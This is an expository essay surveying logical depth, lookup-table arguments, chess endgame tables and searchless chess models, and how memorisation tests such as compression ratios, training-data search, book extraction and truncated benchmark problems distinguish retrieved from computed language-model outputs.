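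If the tester asks 500 such questions, with new random integers each time, the answers together contain about 3,500 bits. A program that adds the numbers is then far shorter than one that stores all the answers in a table, and the probability of guessing every answer is negligible.

The table could still be in the weights, which have room for far more than 3,500 bits. But there are 19^32 (about 8 × 10^40) possible lists of integers, and no model could store a sum for every one. If the tester draws the lists at random after training, the weights could contain a table for them only by an extraordinary coincidence. Random questions therefore provide strong evidence, relative to the weights, that the model applied some general method to the numbers in the prompt, even though nobody knows how to search the weights for stored answers.

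The 500 answers do not support the conclusion that the model did a long computation. Each sum takes 31 additions, so all 500 take 15,500, and writing out a 3,500-bit table takes thousands of steps anyway. Logical depth is meaningful only on a coarse scale, and on that scale the 500 answers are shallow. Adding more questions strengthens the evidence and increases the total work, but it does not make any single answer harder. Showing that a model can do a long computation requires questions that each need one, and enough of them to make guessing and storage implausible.

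Multiple-choice tests provide even fewer bits. A question with four options gives at most two bits, or one if a quick rule eliminates two of the options. A thousand questions could still rule out blind guessing, but if the benchmark has leaked into the training text, correct answers are no evidence of calculation.

### Work that leaves no trace in the output

Logical depth measures the least computation that could plausibly have produced an output, and the actual history may have involved much more. After Bennett's talk, the physicist Wojciech Zurek asked him about a rival measure, thermodynamic depth, and Bennett answered that it depends on an object's history and not just on its present state. An igneous rock, which forms from molten material, could have great thermodynamic depth because a lot of energy dissipated as it formed, but its logical depth is small.

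A model can spend 20,000 tokens computing 17 × 24 and checking the result several ways before it writes 408. If it has 8 billion weights, this takes about 320 trillion operations. The answer is still shallow relative to the prompt, because a program can multiply the two numbers almost instantly. Its shallowness therefore doesn't show that the model retrieved 408 from memory.

A model may have to do a lot of work to find an answer that is too short to be deep. It might search through millions of cases to establish that a conjecture is false and then reply only "no", which is a shallow output. If it also printed a counterexample, the output might be deep, because the counterexample could contain hundreds of bits that only a long search would find.

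A wrong answer can also be deep. Suppose that a model with greedy decoding attempts a long calculation, makes several mistakes and prints a wrong 200-digit number. Relative to the prompt alone, the number may be indistinguishable from random digits. Given the weights, a short but slow program can produce it by running the model and repeating the mistakes. If no faster program predicts those mistakes, the number is as deep as a correct result of the same length could be. Even if somebody could prove that an output was deep relative to the weights, the proof would show that the computation was hard to avoid, but not that the model had reasoned correctly.

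## Lookup tables, trained weights and stored computation

Retrieving an answer does not rule out computation, because the answer had to be produced earlier. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of retrieval, a machine that converses without working anything out.

The machine is meant to pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that anyone could type in an hour and keeping those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each new remark from the judge, it narrows the list to conversations that match the exchange so far and picks again.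 A smaller version stores a tree with one prepared reply to each possible remark.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it beforehand. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

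Whether a machine is intelligent and whether it computed its reply are different questions, though. Block also imagines a machine that imitates a person by calculating the motion of every particle in their body. He doubts that this machine is intelligent either, although it does a very large computation for every reply. With the conversation tree, the programmers clearly did the work in advance, and the machine only follows branches.

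### How large the table would be

Block himself raises the objection that the tree would be too large to build. He cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, but if half the sentences are the judge's, it still has 10^750 final branches.

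In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He assumes that the universe can store one bit in every cube with sides of 10^(−35) metres, the smallest scale at which storage makes physical sense. This comes to about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^670 plausible texts of 670 characters. That is more than 10^200, so a table the size of the universe would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The length grows only with the logarithm of the storage, so even a table of 10^1200 bits would last for about 800 words.

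*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time a signal needs to cross the table at the speed of light, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation. A table with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds, or fewer than 20 words.

These limits apply to a machine that is ready for any conversation. Passing one particular test takes far less storage, because the machine needs only that conversation, so the judge has to choose unpredictably. If the judge draws k conversations at random, a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has a probability below e^(−k/16) of responding sensibly in more than 75% of the sample. That bound is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 10^27 for k = 1,000. Testing with randomly chosen sums rules out a stored table of answers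 for the same reason.

Block answers the size objection by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the definition of intelligence he is attacking. Shieber accepts this but rejects Block's further suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might let the tapes fit inside a human head. According to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. The practical limit on storage is what matters for judging a real model, whose storage is tiny compared with the universe.

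But the limit only rules out a complete table. Block himself proposes a hybrid that combines a relatively small number of trees with tricks like those of an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning "you" into "I". A language model could also combine stored replies with general methods, and we can't tell whether a given answer came from a stored reply or a general method by counting possible conversations.

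### Chess endgame tables

A chess endgame table stores answers for a small part of chess, as Block's table does for conversation, and it fits on real computers. It lists every position with certain pieces left on the board and records whether the player to move wins, loses or draws with best play. Sunehag (2026) uses it in *From Grind to Grasp* to illustrate the difference between depth and complexity. The rules of chess determine every entry, so the table has a short description, but generating the table takes extensive computation.

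A program can fill the table by working backwards from the end of the game:

1. List all the positions, and mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

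Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program completes the smaller tables first. Three different pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, or about half a million positions counting whose turn it is. Seven different pieces give about 6.3 trillion. A chess program uses the finished table by converting the position into a row number and reading one entry.

A move chosen from the table is therefore both computed and retrieved. One program computed the move when filling the table, and another retrieved it during the game. The two descriptions would conflict only if they referred to the same run.

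The whole table's depth, like that of the digits of π, is hardly more than the time needed to write it out. An efficient version of the procedure handles each legal move only a few times, so its running time is roughly proportional to the number of positions. Printing a stored copy also takes time proportional to the table's length. A single entry is shallow too, because it has only three possible values and carries less than two bits.

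A selection of entries can be much deeper for its length than the whole table. If a short rule chooses 1,000 seven-piece positions, and quick rules of thumb leave half a bit of uncertainty about each result, a fast program has to store about 500 bits, while a short program has to compute the results. That computation takes trillions of steps if no method is much better than filling the table. The 1,000 results would then be about as deep as the whole table, although the fast program can print them in a few thousand steps.

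Storing a result is worthwhile if people need it often enough. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* derives a break-even rule for databases that compares the storage a result takes up with the derivation work it saves, weighted by how often the query comes up. An endgame table is an extreme case of storing results in advance, because most of its positions will never occur in a game.

### Chess without search

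No table can cover every chess position, but training can store some of the benefits of earlier searches in a network's weights. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran Stockfish, a chess program that searches possible continuations, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single computer. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates.

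The trained model scores each legal move and picks the best, without examining any replies. Its largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8% and was clearly stronger in a tournament between programs.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that the model has never seen. The training data included 14.7% of the positions in their test games, mostly from openings, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions. The size of the model supports their argument. They sorted the estimates into 128 levels, so each estimate takes 7 bits and a plain table of all 15.3 billion would take about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits each, the model's 270 million weights hold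 fewer than 9 billion bits. The weights therefore don't contain the uncompressed table, although estimates for similar positions are related and would compress. The weights may still contain many fragments of the table that the model recombines.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar model on best moves alone. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn is promoted, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the model still made legal moves 99.6% of the time and found the entire solution to 54.7%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary puzzles. It had evidently learned rules that apply beyond the positions it had seen. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's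 first choice. Matching the first choice is a harsh test because many moves win on such a board, but only 13.8% of the model's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to these boards much better than its ability to choose good ones.

The model therefore computes a new estimate for each position, using methods that training extracted from earlier searches. It does not search, but it still needs a lot of computation. Scoring one move takes a forward pass over about 79 tokens, or roughly 43 billion operations, so a position with 30 legal moves takes about 1.3 trillion. Stockfish gets 1.5 seconds for the same 30 moves, enough for probably a few hundred billion operations at most on one processor core. Training may have replaced a search that branches from move to move with a larger amount of simple arithmetic that a computer can do mostly in parallel.

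The labelled data is not essential either. BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project, comes from a family of models that learn through self-play with search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it plays at grandmaster level with a single forward pass per move. The search again happened before the game, this time during training.

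### Measuring work from a given starting point

Sunehag offers a way to measure how much a stored resource helps. He measures description length on one fixed universal machine and counts work on the system under evaluation, starting from its current state, which for a language model includes the weights. This avoids the problem posed by an operating system that prints the human genome when someone presses "H". Storing the genome in the system reduces the work it has to do but doesn't change the description length on the fixed machine.

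The basic quantity is the least work that the system needs to reach an acceptable answer when it can receive up to a given number of bits of extra input, such as a hint. Sunehag defines the depth of a task from a given state as

depth = least work with at most C + s bits of extra input,

where C is the length of the shortest program on the universal machine that produces an acceptable answer to the question, and s is a small margin. Any acceptable answer counts, which suits theorems with many possible proofs.

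Like Bennett's second attempt, the definition applies to one input at a time, so it can miss a fast randomised method. Sunehag treats random sampling separately, by asking how much work a model needs to succeed with a required probability. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten needs 22 attempts to be 90% sure of a success, while one that succeeds in two out of five needs only 5. Training can produce this improvement even if both models needed the same amount of work to write the answer when the input dictated every token.

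Sunehag's search example shows how information replaces work. A checking program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a system must find it. The system receives the first few bits as a hint and tests every string that begins with them, in alphabetical order. Each test counts as one unit of work. Suppose the correct string is all ones, so the system always tests it last. For n = 40, the work is as follows:

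| Bits of the answer supplied | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

A system given h bits of the answer needs 2^(n − h) tests, so each further bit halves the number of tests. The table also shows that a system that can run only 1,000 tests needs 31 bits of the answer, and one that can run a million needs 21.

The shortest description of the answer stays small however large n is, because a fixed program can find the string by running the same search. If that program and the margin total 400 bits and n is 1,000, the depth is at least 2^600 tests. This bound holds only for a system that searches in this order, since one that started with the string of all ones would need a single test.

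If the system stores the string after finding it, finding it again can take almost no work. Sunehag uses the term *work-reducing information* for stored information that lowers the minimum work a task requires, and he measures it by the work it saves, not by its length in bits. To find the saving, one compares the minimum work in two states of the system that differ only in the stored item, with the same task and permitted hint length. A long enough hint can eliminate the saving by providing the same help from outside.

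Stored information can also save work without containing any past results. One example is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by adding the value of their right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 = 0. After two updates, a cell equals its starting value plus the starting value two places to the right, because the cell in between has been added twice and cancels out. Applying the same argument to pairs of updates, then to groups of four and so on, shows that after 1,024 updates the cell equals its starting value plus the starting value 1,024 places to the right. Finding that one cell's value by simulating the updates takes 524,800 additions. A system that stores this rule, which is a few lines long, can move along the row and do one addition instead.

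Somebody first has to discover such a shortcut, fill the endgame table or train the model. Sunehag uses *acquisition depth* for the depth of this earlier task of producing a state that meets stated requirements. It depends on the starting point, so adapting a trained model to a new task may take far less work than training one from scratch. A successful training run gives an upper limit, but a lower limit requires ruling out every way of reaching a suitable state with less computation. The 8,864 days of Stockfish time count towards the work of producing the searchless chess model if labelling the data is part of the task, but not if the researchers start with labelled data.

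### Testing for reuse

To test whether a run used a stored component, Sunehag replaces that component with a valid alternative and runs the system again on the same input. He compares whether the two runs finish, what they output, how much work they do and what they store for later use. If any of these differ, the original run depended on the component. This dependence counts as reuse if earlier work had produced the component and nobody supplied it again in the input.

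If we remove a chess engine's endgame table and the engine finds the same move only after a long search, the extra work shows that the original run used the table. If removing the table changes nothing, the engine may have a second copy of the result, so the test doesn't prove that the information was absent. A change also doesn't prove that the table saved work overall, because another input or method might reach the answer with just as little work without it.

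The test is harder to apply to a language model. A forward pass takes about the same amount of computation whatever the weights contain, so removing a stored result can change the output or the number of tokens generated, but it barely changes the computation per token. It is also unclear which weights make up one component and what would be a valid replacement for it. If arbitrarily damaging some weights ruins an answer, the answer depended on those weights, but they may have stored a fact, a method or something as general as grammar.

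Memorised answers and learned methods both pass this test, because both can result from earlier work and reduce the work needed later. A model that has stored the digits of 2^100 does not have to calculate them, and a model that knows how to multiply does not have to discover a method. Counting the tasks that benefit does not reliably distinguish the two either. As Sunehag points out, a table of many answers can help with a large family of tasks, while a short method, like the one for the row of cells, may help only with a narrow one. Correct answers to randomly chosen questions, like the random sums, are better evidence of a method.

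### Why useful sequences must be deep

If stored results save so much work, one might expect any widely useful store to be deep. For infinite sequences of bits, the theorem of Juedes and colleagues that weakly useful sequences are strongly deep makes this precise. In full, a sequence x is weakly useful if a single computable time limit meets these conditions:

- Machines that can look up any bit of x produce other sequences, and must output the nth bit of each within the time limit. The limit depends only on the number of binary digits in n.
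- The decidable sequences that these machines can produce do not form a negligible set among all decidable sequences.

"Negligible" has an exact meaning here, which can be described with a gambler who bets at fair odds on the successive bits of an unknown sequence. A set of decidable sequences is negligible if, for every k, a computable strategy can start with at most 2^(−k) units of money and reach at least 1 unit on every sequence in the set. A single computable method must supply the strategies for all k.

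The halting list qualifies because machines with access to it can produce every decidable sequence in polynomial time. Random sequences do not qualify, because ordinary machines can produce the same decidable sequences that a machine can produce quickly with a random sequence, under a single, possibly different, computable time limit. The sequences that ordinary machines can produce under any one such limit form a negligible set.

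No model's weights can satisfy the theorem's conditions, because weights are finite. A programmer can copy any finite file into a machine's program, so anything machines can produce within a computable time limit by reading the file, they can also produce without a separate file within some computable time limit. The resulting set is therefore always negligible. The theorem also allows any computable time limit, including ones far too long for any real computer. It can suggest why useful weights might be deep, but it cannot prove that they are.

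For finite weights, a more direct argument uses the slow growth law, which implies that the weights must be deep if a short program can use them to produce a deep output quickly. Finding a prime factor p of RSA-896 takes about 10^22 operations by known methods, but a model with 8 billion weights that has memorised p can recite it in a few trillion. Its weights must therefore be about 10^22 operations deep relative to RSA-896 and the factoring software, ignoring constants and assuming that no much faster factoring method exists. Memorising a single prime is enough to make weights this deep, so the depth of a model's weights is no evidence that they contain a general method.

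## Tests for memorised text and how they treat computed text

Nobody can read a model's weights and list the texts they contain, so researchers test for memorised text indirectly. They search for prompts that bring a text out, measure the probabilities that the model assigns to it, or look for it in the training data. Much of this work comes from disputes about copyright and privacy, where the question is whether a model stores a particular text. Whether the same tests can distinguish retrieval from computation depends on how they treat four kinds of output:

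- a copied proof, which appears word for word in the training text,
- a paraphrased proof, which puts an argument from the training text into new words,
- a newly derived proof, whose argument appears nowhere in the training text,
- a long calculation, which the model carries out with a method it has learned.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a training text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. For a model M and a text y, the adversarial compression ratio is

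ACR(M, y) = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes M output y),

where M uses greedy decoding. A ratio above 1 means that the text is memorised. A stricter version of the test sets the threshold at the ratio that an ordinary text compressor achieves. The shortest prompt is a practical stand-in for the shortest program in K(y given weights), with the model as the machine that runs it.

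Some tests give a model the opening of a text and ask it to continue. A developer can defeat these tests by instructing or training the model not to quote the text, even though the weights still contain it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on invented author profiles, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of the second training, the model could no longer exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them.

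Trying every prompt is impossible, so the team used an optimiser that swaps tokens in the prompt to make the target text more likely. It starts with five tokens. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it tries with five more. The optimiser may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but never too high.

The main results are for Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public training data. The optimiser found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random token sequences, or for sentences from news articles that appeared after the model's training. It found one for 47 of 100 famous quotations, and the average ratio across all 100 was 1.17. Results for Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between those for the news and the quotations, and the memorised Wikipedia sentences were ones that occur many times on the web.

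The result for random sequences follows from the counting argument that most strings are incompressible. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random sequence in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt. The news sentences are a better check because ordinary prose is fairly predictable. The model's code length for it is well below that for random tokens, yet the test did not classify the news sentences as memorised.

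The test is sensitive to exact wording. When ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, the share counted as memorised fell from 47% to 11%, and the average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68.

A short prompt can also elicit a long text that the model computes. In a footnote, Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of asking a chat model to count from 1 to 1,000. If each number and each comma is one token, the output has 1,999 tokens, and an eight-token prompt gives a ratio of about 250, more than 200 times the average for famous quotations. They call such prompts a grey area and leave them aside because their concern is copyright in creative works. A request for 2^1,000 is similar if the model can multiply reliably, since a few tokens determine 302 digits. A request for digits of π is also similar if the model has a method for computing them.

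The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. Whenever a model with greedy decoding writes something longer than its prompt, the ratio for that output is above 1, because the prompt is itself a shorter text that elicits it. If a 50-token statement of a theorem leads to a 1,000-token proof, the ratio is at least 20, whether the model copied, paraphrased or derived the proof. The definition avoids this problem by applying only to texts in the training data, so that condition, not the ratio, separates a copied proof from a new one. The condition doesn't help when a calculation appears in the training data but the model can also do it by itself.

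This test cannot detect a memorised one-token answer, because the ratio for such an answer can never be above 1. A model could therefore store the answer to every question in a multiple-choice benchmark and still pass.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Morris and colleagues deal with computed text by subtracting what a model could produce from general knowledge. Let M be the trained model and R a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data. The unintended memorisation of a text x is

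K(x given R) − K(x given R and M).

This is the number of bits that M's weights save once R is available. K is not computable, so the estimate uses code lengths instead. It is the code length of x under R minus the code length of x under M or R, whichever predicts x better. If M predicts x no better than R does, the result is zero.

Their example is 2^100, which has 31 digits. If M gives the correct digits with near certainty, the result depends on whether R can multiply. If R can, and gives the whole answer a probability of 1/2, the code length under R is one bit, so M has memorised at most one bit. If R cannot multiply and treats the digits as random, the code length is about 103 bits, and the measure counts them all as memorised even if M calculated the answer.

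The result therefore depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues use a model that is trained on far more data than M and is often larger. It is more likely to have learned the general methods that M uses, but it may also have memorised the same famous passages, so a well-known proof that both models can reproduce has zero unintended memorisation.

The definition does not account for running time, because K places no limit on how long a program may run. If N is RSA-896 and p is one of its prime factors, K(p given N) is tiny with or without the weights, because a short program can find p by trial division. By the exact definition, a model that recites p when given N has therefore memorised almost nothing. But the practical estimate would be around 448 bits, because a reference model that has not seen the factors cannot predict them.

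Time affects the estimate only because a reference model does a limited amount of computation before each token. If a text shows every step of a long calculation, the reference model can easily predict each step from the earlier ones, so the code length is small and measured memorisation is low. If the text gives only the question and the final answer, the reference model may fail to predict the answer directly, and the same result then looks memorised.

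In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) classify counting to 1,000 as learning rather than a grey area, because a model can do it without having seen the exact sequence. They compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker relies more on memory, because the German speaker could have guessed many of the words.

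To measure this difference, they train one copy of a model with a text and another without it. The second copy's lowest loss on the text during training measures how well a model can predict it from the rest of the training data. The text counts as memorised once the first copy's loss on it falls below that level.

This method can contradict simpler ones about the same training run. The team trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and followed three of them, one common, one less common and one rare. With a fixed loss threshold, memorisation began after 6 passes through the data for the common string, 10 for the less common one and 12 for the rare one. The two-copy method reversed this order. The common string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so the copy that never saw it could still predict it well, and the copy trained on it took longer to do better.

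Retraining a large model for each text takes far too much compute. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) describes a check that needs only one model. A continuation counts as memorised if it is likely after its own opening and much less likely after other openings drawn from the training data. On 50 passages, the resulting score correlated at 0.71 with a score from retraining. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods labelled as memorised turned out to be common phrases.

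This check excludes stock phrases but not computed answers. The digits of 2^100 are likely after the question "What is 2^100?" and extremely unlikely after anything else, so a correctly computed answer meets both conditions for memorised text.

### How many bits the weights can hold

Measuring memorisation in bits also lets researchers estimate a model's total capacity. Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any reduction in their code length must come from memorisation.

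Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. The average was 3.51 for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32 bits, so doubling the precision added little. One model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the random sequences.

Other experiments give different figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier result of about 2 bits per weight when a model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment of Morris and colleagues with random labels and obtained about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of extra weights that developers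 add to a finished model. It found 2.0 bits per weight for one of them, which is a lower bound, partly because training was short. A model's capacity is probably a few bits per weight at most, but no single figure applies in all cases.

Even the highest of these figures limits how much a model can have stored as a table. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. For the searchless chess model, the limit falls from nearly 9 billion bits to about one billion, less than 1% of the size of the table it learned from. Both calculations extend a result from much smaller models.

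Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text, after removing duplicates. As the training set grew, memorisation of individual passages rose until the models were full and then fell, while the models' predictions for new text improved. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether they completed it exactly. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. Those trained on large sets completed a few, but no more often than unseen ones. A model can therefore reproduce a training text exactly through generalisation alone, at least when the passage is short and occurs only once in the training data.

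### Searching the training text

If developers publish a model's training data, anyone can check whether an output appears in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents and takes an average of 4.5 seconds for a response of about 450 tokens. It is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows it, so it can find a passage the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

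For each position in the response, the system finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs in the training data. A match cannot continue past a full stop or a line break, so a copied proof shows up as a series of matching sentences. The system keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the response, giving priority to long matches with rare words, and displays up to ten source documents for each match.

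In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The system found one step of the model's solution word for word in the training data, the calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210. This calculation could appear in any textbook on the subject. The match doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

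Small changes in wording can prevent the search from finding the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Changing the symbols in a proof would have the same effect. Searches that compare meaning can find such cases, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with reworded benchmark problems, but they need a threshold for how similar two arguments must be to count as a match.

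A complete match proves that a text is shallow relative to the training data, but not that the model's weights contain it.

### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested model weights directly for memorised text, using 200 books and 14 models. They took 100-token passages from throughout each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a code length of at most 10 bits for the 50 tokens.

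They checked this threshold on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below 10^(−13)%, and so a code length of about 50 bits or more. This wide gap makes false alarms unlikely for prose of this kind.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages in a large collection of books. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*.

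Cooper and colleagues then had the same model generate all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first six tokens of its opening sentence. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Their program supplied chapter headings when the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter, but otherwise the model continued from its own output alone. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, similarly reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with Llama 3 70B. They found that popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them.

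Commercial models can recite books too. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked models to continue a book from its opening words (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

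Reciting a novel takes on the order of 100,000 forward passes, so even a very long run is compatible with pure retrieval.

Tests that require an exact match miss some memorised passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allows up to five small edits. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the probability of an exact continuation was zero, but the probability of a nearly exact one was 86%. This looser test detects memorised text with changes in punctuation or a single word, but not a memorised proof restated in new words.

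Extraction tests also work less well for calculations than for novels. If a training text lists the squares of the numbers from 1 to 100, a model that can multiply will continue the list from the halfway point even if it hasn't memorised it, and the test will count the second half as extracted. The control experiments with new novels don't rule this out, because nobody can calculate how a novel continues.

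### Truncated problems and newly generated arithmetic

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to benchmark problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and checked whether the models could write the rest of the problem and give the right answer. They compared Alibaba's mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, they used problems from a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model.

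| Given the first 60% of the problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of question reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: rest of question reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of them. Given 60% of the text of problems from the AIME, an annual competition, it completed 6 of 30 from 2024 and none from 2025.

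The completion rates are strong evidence that the questions were in the Qwen model's training data. The rates of correct answers are harder to interpret. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a Qwen model writes out the missing part of the question and then works through a solution, so it clearly recalled the question but may have computed the answer. The comparisons are also uneven. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw the whole question under the same conditions, so its low score on partial questions means little. The Qwen model solved only 7% of the complete LiveMathBench problems, so these were much harder for it than MATH-500.

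Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic, to test the models on questions that could not have leaked. Each expression combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, or their fractions, squares and cubes, in 1 to 20 operations. The test has 1,000 problems of each length. The answer to one problem with five operations is 8586.00036544592.

A model could memorise the simplest of these problems, since there are only 101 × 101 × 4 = 40,804 one-operation expressions if we count just those with whole numbers. With five operations there are more than 10^15, too many to store.

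With the models' standard chat format, accuracy declined gradually as the number of steps increased. Without it, accuracy was highest at three steps and then declined. One would expect a decline from a model that calculates and sometimes makes mistakes. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, a model would solve 77% of five-step problems and 36% of 20-step problems. Stored answers have no such reason to become less reliable as the number of steps increases. Like sums of random integers, these problems test for a learned method, not for logical depth.

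Wu and colleagues also used the new problems to investigate why reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for correct answers, had improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, correct rewards led to steady improvement, but random rewards did not. The researchers conclude that training with random rewards helps the model retrieve memorised answers. Leaked questions plausibly explain part of the improvement on MATH-500, but the two sets of problems differ in more than novelty. The Qwen model initially scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the chat format and 72.2% without it, so some of the improvement may come from learning to deal with the format, as Wu and colleagues point out.

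### Four kinds of output compared

The table shows the result each test would give for the four kinds of output. The compression ratio results follow the rule that the text must occur in the training data.

| Test | Copied proof | Paraphrased proof | Newly derived proof | Long calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial compression ratio | Memorised, if a short prompt elicits it | Does not apply, because the wording is new | Does not apply | Memorised, if the training data contains it and a short prompt elicits it |
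| Unintended memorisation | Many bits, unless the reference model also knows the proof | Some bits, if the model knows the argument and the reference model does not | Few bits, if the reference model can follow the argument as well | Few bits if the steps are shown, possibly many for the answer alone |
| Retraining without the source | Memorised, if every copy is removed | Dependent on the source, if the model can no longer produce the argument | No source to remove | Not memorised, if other examples teach the method |
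| Exact search of the training data | Matching sentences throughout | Short matches only | Short matches only | Matches for routine steps |
| Continuation from the first half | Memorised | Not memorised, though the original may be | No original to test | Memorised, if the model can continue the calculation |
| Completion of a truncated problem | Question leaked | Question leaked | Question leaked, if it is public | No leak, if the numbers are random |
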